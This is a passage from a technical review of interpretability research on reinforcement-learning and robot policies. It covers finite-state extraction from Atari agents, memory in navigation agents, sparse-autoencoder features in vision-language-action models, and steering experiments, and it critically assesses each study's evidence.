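3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that everything it remembers or sees has to pass through these units.
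4. If the score drops, fine-tune the modified network to match the original policy's action probabilities.
5. Run the modified network and enter every transition in a table.
6. Merge states, and then observations, that the table gives no reason to keep apart.

An ordinary tanh unit is steep around zero, so its output is rarely near zero. The encoder therefore uses φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat there. A layer of 64 such units could represent about 3.4 × 10³⁰ different states, but the Pong agent visited only about 380.

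Koul and colleagues first tried the method on small networks trained by imitation on tasks where they knew the smallest correct machine. On three tasks that needed different kinds of memory, they recovered this machine in 11 of 12 settings. The number of three-valued units can matter a great deal. In a task that depends on whether a string has even numbers of 0s and 1s, the method produced the correct four-state machine with 16 units, but a 115-state machine with eight.

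They then extracted machines from agents for six Atari games. In Pong, merging reduced 373 states to three, one for each action, and the machine still won 21–0. Each observation led to the same next state regardless of the current state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy did not need memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation symbol, so it followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

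The method worked less well on Breakout. Inserting the autoencoders cut the score from 773 to between 25 and 85, and fine-tuning raised it only to between 377 and 423. The modified network didn't press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The extracted machine therefore describes a retrained network that behaves differently from the original. When the scores match, as in Pong, the machine is a more plausible explanation of the original policy, but the two networks could still use memory differently.

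### How merging can mislead

A small hypothetical machine shows why the conclusion about Pong may be wrong. Suppose an agent repeats the same four steps in a deterministic game, and two three-valued units are enough to represent its hidden state.

| State | Units | Action | Observation seen there | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | (1, 0) | up | o1 | S2 |
| S2 | (1, 1) | up | o2 | S3 |
| S3 | (0, 1) | down | o3 | S4 |
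| S4 | (−1, 0) | down | o4 | S1 |

The full transition table has 16 cells, one for each combination of state and observation, but play fills only four. The merging algorithm that Koul and colleagues cite was designed for incomplete tables, and it can fill an empty cell with whatever entry allows a merge. S1 and S2 have the same action and no conflicting entries, so they merge into one state, Up. S3 and S4 merge into Down in the same way. Now o1 and o4 always lead to Up, while o2 and o3 always lead to Down.

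The recordings could come from a policy that reacts to the screen and has no memory, as the merged machine suggests, or from one that ignores the screen and counts its steps. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to put the network in S1 and show it o3, a combination that never occurs in play. The network's next action will be "up" if it counts steps and "down" if it reacts to the screen.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that in real machines, merging had combined frames with very different meanings. They therefore worked with the unmerged machines and simplified only the drawings, for example by replacing a long unbranched sequence with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, the states from which the next state depends on the observation.

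They also tested whether the decision points matter. At each one, they removed the least-used branch, sent the machine down the most-used branch instead, and kept the change if the score did not fall by more than a set tolerance. The table shows the number of decision points for the smaller of two autoencoder sizes.

| Game | Unmerged machine | After removing branches | After merging instead |
|---|---|---|---|
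| Pong | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 41 |

The Boxing machine had no decision points before merging and 19 afterward. Merging therefore created its apparent dependence on the screen, as in the small example.

Danesh and colleagues could remove every decision point without lowering the score in all seven Atari games they studied, which left a fixed sequence of actions. In another Pong machine, the agent chose between three loops at the start of each round. The ball started in slightly different places in odd and even rounds, and always choosing the same loop won just as many points. Yet a saliency method highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which suggests a sensible strategy.

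These tests show that the machines didn't need the screen to score well, although some did branch on screen input. The games had no randomness, so a fixed sequence of actions could work every time. In Lunar Lander, which does have randomness, most decision points mattered. When the researchers added randomness to Atari games, different episodes produced largely separate chains of states, and the machines were hard to read.

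Danesh and colleagues removed branches from the extracted machines, not from the original networks. Starting Pong after a random delay would be a simple test of an original network. A network that plays a fixed sequence of moves should then miss the ball, while one that tracks the ball should still return it.

### Giving one agent's memory to another

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that need memory to navigate. The agents moved through simulated copies of real houses towards a point given as coordinates. They received their position and heading relative to their starting point, but had no vision or touch sensors to detect walls. Each agent was an LSTM trained with rewards for reaching the goal and for getting closer to it.

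In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Their efficiency was 62.9%, on a measure that compares each path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits had an efficiency of 46%, even when the researchers specified which way it should turn at each wall.

To test how far back the memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues recomputed the hidden state at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. This is a necessity test on the original network, because it removes only old information. The recomputed states may be unusual, since the network normally starts from an empty memory only at the beginning of an episode. But agents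 trained with a memory of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could manage, also did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

A linear probe on the hidden state predicted with 98% accuracy whether the agent had just hit something. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 activations reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for random guessing, but the accuracy of always giving the more common answer would be a fairer baseline. Silencing the ten units and checking whether the agent can still follow walls would test whether the agent uses them.

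In the most unusual experiment, the researchers copied an agent's final hidden state, after it had travelled from a starting point S to a target T, into a second blind agent, which then had to make the same journey or the journey back. The second agent did much better than it would have without the transferred memory, and usually skipped the first agent's detours. A stored list of moves would not easily explain these shortcuts or the second agent's ability to travel from T to S.

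The memory transfer is an intervention on the second agent, and it changed what that agent did. For the first agent, the evidence is closer to what a probe provides. The second agent is a separate network, so its success shows that the first agent's memory contains usable information about the house, but not that the first agent used it in the same way. Returning the memory to the first agent at S would test that more directly. Transferring a memory from a different house would also help rule out the possibility that any well-formed memory improves navigation.

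Wijmans and colleagues also decoded detailed maps of free space from the memory. The maps tended to leave out detours, and the researchers concluded that agents forget them. However, a decoder can miss information that is present. The second agent's shortcuts don't show that the detours were forgotten either, because an agent that remembered a dead end would also avoid it. It would be useful to know how good a map the same decoder could make from only a list of the places the agent had visited.

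### Injecting a memory that already contains the route

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) put a memory back into the same network. Their agents played a level several times in a row and kept their hidden state between attempts. In the main task, the agent sees a 3 by 3 patch of a 10 by 10 maze. It explores until it finds the goal, then settles on a good route and repeats it.

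Li and colleagues found that once an agent has settled, its hidden state moves around a closed loop, with one lap per attempt. They found these loops in several Procgen games and in three kinds of recurrent network. To measure the loops' stability, they started two runs from slightly different states and tracked the distance δ between them. The average of log(δ_{t+1}/δ_t) was below zero for trained networks, so the runs moved closer together, and above zero for untrained ones. Hidden states usually returned to their loop after the researchers added noise, but took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent has to react to many moving objects.

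The loops alone don't show that the network's memory holds anything useful. An agent that repeats its route sees the same observations repeatedly, and Li and colleagues prove that a network will then settle into a single loop if each update shrinks the difference between any two hidden states by a fixed factor. A more interesting result came from starting a network in 100,000 random hidden states and feeding it the same sequence of observations each time. The network settled into many different loops, only some of which produced the actions that would lead to those observations. If the final loop depends on the starting state, the network must retain some information about that state, which is necessary for any memory.

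The researchers tested what the hidden state contributes by injecting a settled state at the start of a new attempt. They compared hidden states with routes using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which two datasets correlate most strongly. They then kept or randomized these directions.

| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps before settling on the best route |
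|---|---|
| Empty | about 250 |
| Settled state | about 50 |
| Settled state, only the top directions kept | about 50 |
| Settled state, only the top directions randomized | about 250 |

The results support the claim that these directions carry the information the agent needs to skip its search. Keeping them was enough for the agent to skip it, and randomizing them removed the whole advantage. Randomizing them probably didn't damage the network in general, because the agent then took about as long as one with an empty memory, rather than longer.

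Some controls are missing. The researchers could have injected a settled state from another maze to check that the benefit depends on having the right route. They could also have randomized an equal number of other directions for comparison. A stronger test would be to write a route of their choice into the top directions and check whether the agent follows it. The published figures are the peaks of distributions, and they come from one kind of agent, a maze solver trained by an evolutionary algorithm. For the Procgen agents, the evidence linking hidden states to routes is correlational.

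### When reward does not teach the agent to remember

A task can call for memory that the agent never learns to keep. The hidden-state machines that Allchin used provide many examples. At each step, a machine receives a symbol, which the agent chooses half the time and chance chooses otherwise. The agent earns a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepting state. If V(q, r) is the best possible chance of success from state q with r steps left, it follows from the values for one step fewer:

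V(q, r) = ½ max_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + ½ mean_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

where δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a. This makes it possible to compare an agent's success with the best achievable.

The agents had most trouble with permutation machines, in which no symbol ever takes two different states to the same next state. One example tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even. An agent can't work this out from the last few symbols, because every earlier 1 still matters. By contrast, the state of a machine that tracks only the last symbol doesn't depend on any earlier ones. A linear probe mostly failed to recover the machine's state for 86 of the 103 permutation machines, but for only 20 of the 50 others.

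Allchin suggests that agents fail to learn the state because reward gives too little information about early choices. In the even-or-odd task, a single later random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent did before. The mathematical argument assumes that the agent's later actions don't respond to the symbols it sees, which may not be true of a trained policy. Most of the agents that failed to learn the state also earned poor rewards, and only 2 of the 106 reached 85% of the best possible success rate. It therefore makes sense to check an agent's performance on a task before looking for the task's state in its memory.

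Allchin trained seven policies with an extra loss for predicting the hidden state. In these policies, edits along the probe's direction produced the expected action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions. This is good evidence that these policies used the state, but it may not apply to policies trained only by reward, for which results are mixed.

### Predicting where a foraging agent will go

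*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes ForageWorld, a 96 by 96 grid where an agent has to find food and water, avoid predators and sleep. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly recover. The researchers trained a recurrent policy with PPO and also added a loss for predicting the agent's position relative to the centre of the map.

In each new arena, the agent first made loops that started and ended near the centre, then travelled more directly between patches it had already found. Regressions on its choices showed that it was more likely to return to patches that it had visited recently or that had provided more food. A decoder given the agent's hidden state could predict its position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this a strong indicator of planning.

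Decoding an agent's position 50 steps ahead from its hidden states is weaker evidence of planning than it may appear. The extra loss trains the network to track its current position, which can be a good predictor of its position 50 steps later, especially if the agent tends to stay near a patch or follow a familiar route. The decoder was also a recurrent network, so it could combine a series of hidden states into a prediction that no single state contained. A decoder given only the agent's past positions, heading and hunger would be a useful baseline. If the hidden state gave much better predictions than that baseline, the next step would be to change the decoded destination and see whether the agent goes to the new one, as researchers did with routes in the Sokoban agent.

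### Small subnetworks and world models

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* searches for memory in the weights instead of the activations. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a world model, and its policy acts on the world model's recurrent state. The study used gradients to choose which parameters to keep, and found subnetworks that performed the task as well as the full agent with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters.

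This shows that a small subnetwork can be enough, but not that the full agent normally relies on it. Choosing which parameters to keep is a form of training, so the search may partly create the solution it finds. This is a serious possibility because applying the same selection to agents early in training improved them. To test whether the original agent relies on the subnetwork, researchers could remove the selected parameters and check whether the agent loses its memory but keeps its other skills, then compare the result with removing the same number of other parameters. In the same study, edits to the agent's behaviour through the subnetworks had an average success rate of 90%. Those edits used gradients to modify the model, so they show that the subnetwork is a good place to retrain the agent, not how the agent used its memory beforehand.

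Researchers can also study a world model without a policy. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict the motion of two objects that can collide. They wanted to edit the network's 192-number hidden state once to change one object's velocity, then have the network predict the next 12 steps with no further input.

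The researchers first recorded how the hidden state differed between pairs of scenes in which one object had different velocities, and found the main directions of these differences. They then used a linear formula to turn any requested change in velocity into an edit to the hidden state along those directions. Of the numbers of directions they tried, four was the smallest that worked. Without changing the method further, they repeated the test on three newly trained networks, and two met all the criteria. The third did well when there were collisions, but only 71.1% of its edits succeeded when there were none. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits meant for the wrong object or the wrong time did not produce the intended motion.

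Liu and Chen's directed intervention is careful, and they also report a useful negative result. When they tried to change an object's position instead, the predictions passed the basic accuracy test in all three development networks. But the predictions also passed with a random edit and with no edit, so the test could not show that the position edit had worked.

The researchers estimated that, one step after a successful edit, less than 3% of its effect remained in the four directions where it began, and the rest had spread through the hidden state. Someone who checked only those directions a step later could wrongly conclude that the network had forgotten the edit. The same directions still worked for new edits made up to two steps earlier or later.

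This method would be harder to apply to a policy. Liu and Chen's network received no new observations after the edit and did not have to choose actions. A policy would see the real object in the next frame, which could correct its memory before the edit had much effect on behaviour. Hiding the object just before the edit would prevent this and force the agent to rely on its memory.

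## Sparse autoencoders on game, robot and language policies

Single channels were often readable in the small convolutional networks that play CoinRun and Sokoban, but in the transformers that control robots and write text, one unit usually responds to several unrelated things. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute this to superposition, in which a policy represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of many quantities.

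For example, a layer with two units can represent enemies, coins and saws using three evenly spaced directions: (1, 0) for an enemy, (−0.5, 0.87) for a coin and (−0.5, −0.87) for a saw. All three objects change the first unit, so ablating it damages all three representations. A later layer can still tell the objects apart by multiplying the activations by each direction and setting negative results to zero. An enemy alone gives 1 for "enemy" and 0 for the others. An enemy and a coin together give only 0.5 for each, so the scheme works best when few features are active at once.

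### Training the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from activations recorded while the frozen policy acts. It turns a layer's activations h into a list of feature activations f, then rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

where the first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes activity. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink f and lengthen the directions to avoid the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

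Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced the activity penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest feature activations in each batch, an average of 64 per input. They studied OpenVLA and π0.5, two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For OpenVLA they used 32,768 features for a layer of 4,096 activations. For π0.5 they used only as many features as the layer had activations, while Ahmed and colleagues used four times as many. Unrelated quantities have to share a feature when there are too few, while having too many can split one quantity across several features and leave others that never activate. In three of the four OpenVLA layers Jin and colleagues tried, at most 8% of the features were ever active.

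A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the policy still works, so Jin and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with their reconstruction and ran whole episodes on LIBERO, a set of simulated object-handling tasks.

| Layer | Variance explained | Success, original activations | Success, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
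| π0.5 vision-language backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA failed every task when run on a reconstruction that explained 99.9% of the variance, so the features at its layer 16 leave out something that the policy needs. Jin and colleagues point out that OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins, so a small error can change the bin, and such errors compound over an episode. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which may make it more tolerant of small errors.

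### Matching features to concepts in a rule game

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent puts objects into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. This version had two possible rules, each assigning every shape to a different bucket. The agent first learned to imitate successful moves generated by a program, then trained on reward with a policy-gradient method. It typically tried one rule's bucket and switched to the other rule if the game rejected the move.

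The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with an extra loss term, 0.1 × ‖G(f) − ℓ‖². Here G is a linear map and ℓ is the agent's list of action scores. They matched features to concepts such as "the agent chooses a star" by precision, the share of a feature's firings in which the concept is present. For each concept, they grouped the features with at least 80% precision and measured recall, the share of decisions involving the concept in which at least one feature from the group fired. Average recall was 78.5% for the four shapes and 100% for the four buckets.

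The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive because precision was low. When any feature in a bucket's group fired, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time. A group can be less precise than its individual features if they fire on the same correct decisions but different wrong ones. For example, if four features fire on the same 80 correct decisions and each also fires on 20 different wrong ones, each has 80% precision, but the group has 80/160, or 50%. The recall is also less impressive because the extra loss term trains the features to predict action scores, which determine the bucket. Running the same test on single units and on an untrained agent would show how much the autoencoder and the agent's training each contributed.

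Tan and colleagues did not intervene on any of these features or report running the agent on reconstructed activations, so the evidence is correlational. One feature fires when the agent begins an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, which is correct under only one rule. The feature might represent a guess about the rule or just that move. If it represents a guess, amplifying it should also change where the agent puts stars and squares.

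### Robot policies that learned from demonstrations

OpenVLA and π0.5, like most vision-language-action models, were trained to imitate demonstrations rather than to maximize reward. Studies of them are useful tests of sparse autoencoders, but they aren't direct evidence about what policies learn from reward.

An early steering study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* by Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), avoided sparse autoencoders because they need a lot of data and their features depend on the data used. It studied single neurons in the feed-forward layers instead. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the network's activations, and the researchers labelled the neuron with the words in the model's vocabulary that this vector favours most. They then held groups of neurons with related words at a constant activation. In simulation, OpenVLA's movements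 were on average 27.73% larger when they did this to "fast" neurons than when they did it to "slow" neurons.

The researchers also steered π0-FAST, a related model fine-tuned on their own demonstrations, on a real robot arm. "Low" neurons produced the lowest paths and "slow" neurons the slowest movements, but "high", "fast" and random neurons had little effect. Adding the words to the instruction worked less well than steering. In the speed test, however, the robot carried out only the unedited movements while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test measured only one-step effects. The researchers did not report whether steering affected task success.

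Jin and colleagues later tried the same method on a fine-tuned π0.5, using neurons associated with "red" and "yellow" to steer an arm towards chips of those colours. Over ten runs per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. This isn't a direct replication because the model and concept were different, but it suggests that the words associated with a neuron don't reliably predict its effect.

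In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues looked for features linked to events. They picked out moments that mark the shape of the gripper's path, grouped similar moments, and ranked features by how sharply their activations spiked or switched at those times. They then set one feature at a time to zero throughout an episode, using the edit

h′ = h + D(f′) − D(f)

where D is the decoder and f′ is the edited list of features. This keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors don't affect the result. The table shows average success rates.

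| Layer | No edit | Event-linked features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, zeroing event-linked features did much more damage than zeroing random ones. The size of the edit probably doesn't explain this, because zeroing the most active features did less damage than zeroing the event-linked ones. In the action expert, the part of π0.5 that produces movements, zeroing any highly ranked feature ruined the policy, so the test gives little evidence about the role of event-linked features there.

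The OpenVLA features also don't seem specific to one task. Zeroing features chosen for an event in one task lowered success by 17.8 percentage points on that task and 17.3 on a different one. These necessity tests show that the policy relies on the features, but they may support something as general as reaching or grasping.

Success rates also don't always reflect changes in how a robot does a task. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and all 30 attempts still succeeded. That feature came from the random sample, so a feature can be useful for control without a high event score.

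### Detecting failures and comparing ways to steer

Ahmed and colleagues used named features to detect failures. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was nearly always present when the feature fired, and they retested each name on new episodes. On OpenVLA, the names of autoencoder features held up in the retest, while no single neurons, random directions or features from an untrained copy of the model qualified for a name. In the other two models they studied, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, single activations also matched some movements, as single channels did in the Sokoban agent.

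Ahmed and colleagues tested the decision features by holding them at high values throughout whole episodes. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while other features and random directions had little effect. In π0.5, a feature named for movement along +x reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%, whereas with random features the share was 48%. Ahmed and colleagues say the name is still right, because the feature identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. But anyone using the name to predict the edit's effect would have got the direction wrong. State features such as "bowl grasped" were not tested this way, so the evidence for their names is correlational.

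The failure detector combines how often each named feature has been active recently. On π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. A detector that used all the layer's activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. Their AUROC scores were nearly equal, at 0.991 and 0.988. On a physical robot, the main versions of both detectors did little better than chance, partly because an operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds. These detection results are correlational.

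*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse-autoencoder steering with other methods for improving success. The simplest adds a steering vector, which is the average difference between activations in successful and failed episodes. COAST multiplies the activations by a matrix called a conceptor, which favours directions prominent in successes but not in failures.

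| Policy and simulated tasks | No steering | Average difference | Sparse autoencoder | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% |

All these policies learned from demonstrations. Steering with the sparse autoencoder beat steering with the average difference in four of the five rows, but the conceptor did better in every row and needs no dictionary of features. For LIBERO-10 and MetaWorld, the researchers used partly trained versions of π0.5 to get enough failures to learn from, which also left more room for improvement. The main comparison doesn't include random edits of the same size.

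### Editing a team of quadrotors

In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that had learned from reward to fly eight small quadrotors to their goals while avoiding obstacles. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of 30 activations and first tested it by replacing those activations with its reconstructions. This lowered the share of robots that reached their goals safely only from 99.7% to 99.0%.

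For each new behaviour, they selected features that correlated with related quantities, such as velocity. A second network, trained with PPO, replaced each selected feature f with mf + c at every step, setting m and c based on the current situation. The original policy's weights stayed fixed. Each result below is an average over 1,000 simulated environments.

| | No edit | One fixed feature direction | Linear-probe edit | Learned edits |
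|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.322 | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.085 |
| Robots reaching goals in that task | 88.8% | 88.2% | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| Error in keeping a square formation | 0.280 | 0.466 | 0.315 | 0.086 |
| Robots reaching goals in that task | 99.7% | 0.0% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Camera sightings per episode | 3,596.6 | not tested | not tested | 1,151.3 |
| Robots reaching goals in that task | 92.4% | not tested | not tested | 91.2% |

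*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why fixed directions can do badly. The same change in action can have different effects in different states, so the best steering direction generally depends on the state. The learned edits also had the advantage of training on the new task, so a better comparison is a network trained with the same reward to correct the policy's actions directly. That network reduced the formation error only to 0.247.

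These results show that the features are useful for controlling the robots, but they reveal less about what the original policy represents. The second network receives the cameras' positions, which the policy never saw in training, so the ability to avoid cameras comes from that network. When the researchers let it edit all 30 original activations instead, the robots kept formation badly and only 12.7% of them reached their goals. However, this comparison changed both what the network edited (activations instead of features) and how those were selected. Editing an equal number of randomly chosen features would test whether the choice of features matters.

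### A language model trained to call tools

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, by Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), looks for features that reinforcement learning adds to a language model. It compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with rewards to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. The method uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations at once. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for each model. In one variant, some features belong only to the reward-trained model, some only to the original, and the rest to both.

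The researchers trained 48 crosscoders and replaced the reward-trained model's activations with each one's reconstruction. The model's score on 100 test prompts rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%, a gain of 31.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 9.7 across the crosscoders. Both scores come from the reward-trained model, so the gain does not measure what reinforcement learning added. It also does not isolate the effect of the features that belong only to that model, because the reconstruction uses shared features too. The gain was similar for crosscoders with separate groups of features (30.5 points) and without them (32.9 points).

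The gain is also odd, because a faithful reconstruction should have left the score at 19%. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder removes noise. It may instead pull activations towards those typical of tool use, since half of its training texts were examples of it. Testing a crosscoder trained only on general text would help to tell these explanations apart.

Amplifying a single feature that belonged only to the reward-trained model raised the score by 65 points. This was the best result from many settings tried on 40 prompts, and the researchers did not repeat it on new prompts. Features that belonged only to the original model had no effect, but this was guaranteed because their directions for the reward-trained model are zero. A proper control would have used random directions of the same size.

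The score is generous because it counts an answer as correct if it names any tool listed in the prompt. Before steering, the model in the paper's example asks the user to clarify an unclear request. After steering, it invents a request to split a list, calls the tool for it, and receives the full score. The feature responds to the formatting around tool calls, so it probably makes the model more inclined to produce one. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they measure this inclination and not a new ability. Removing the feature and checking whether tool use falls would test whether the reward-trained model depends on the feature.

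These results add only a little to the evidence on reward-trained policies. The rule-game study is correlational, and the other two show that editing features can change behaviour, but not how the policies normally use those features. None traces a feature from the weights that compute it to the action, as researchers partly did for the Sokoban agent's plans. The rule-game agent and the language model were also first trained by imitation or text prediction, so features found after reward training may have formed earlier. Fitting a single crosscoder to both versions of the rule-game agent, from before and after reward training, could help identify which features changed.

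### Repeat runs and labels

Features can also vary between training runs of an autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same OpenVLA activations from different random starts, and the two shared 81% to 83% of their named features. This is fairly stable, but a study of one autoencoder could still highlight a feature that another would lack. Among the 48 crosscoders, which differed in settings such as size and sparsity, the gain from reconstruction ranged from 7 to 64 points, and reconstruction error hardly predicted it.

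How the training data is prepared also matters. In an earlier study, Swann and colleagues averaged all the activations in each frame before training their autoencoders. They classed fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA features as general and the rest as tied to particular episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues trained on each token's activations separately and found many features whose names still fit in new episodes. They also used a different method to name features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

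Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can sound convincing but be inaccurate. Shportko and colleagues had a language model describe ten leading features of the reward-trained model, then use each description to tell the feature's strongest examples from random texts. Four descriptions reached the researchers' 80% accuracy threshold, and two did no better than chance. A description that fits the strongest examples may still not fit weaker activations, as with the CoinRun feature that responded to platforms as well as saws.

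Fixing the list of concepts in advance makes labels easier to test, but any concept left off the list will be missed. A language model used Ahmed and colleagues' named features to explain 48 OpenVLA failures and identified the right type of failure in 15. The researchers attribute the wrong diagnoses mainly to their list, which covered too few stages of the tasks to tell the failures apart.
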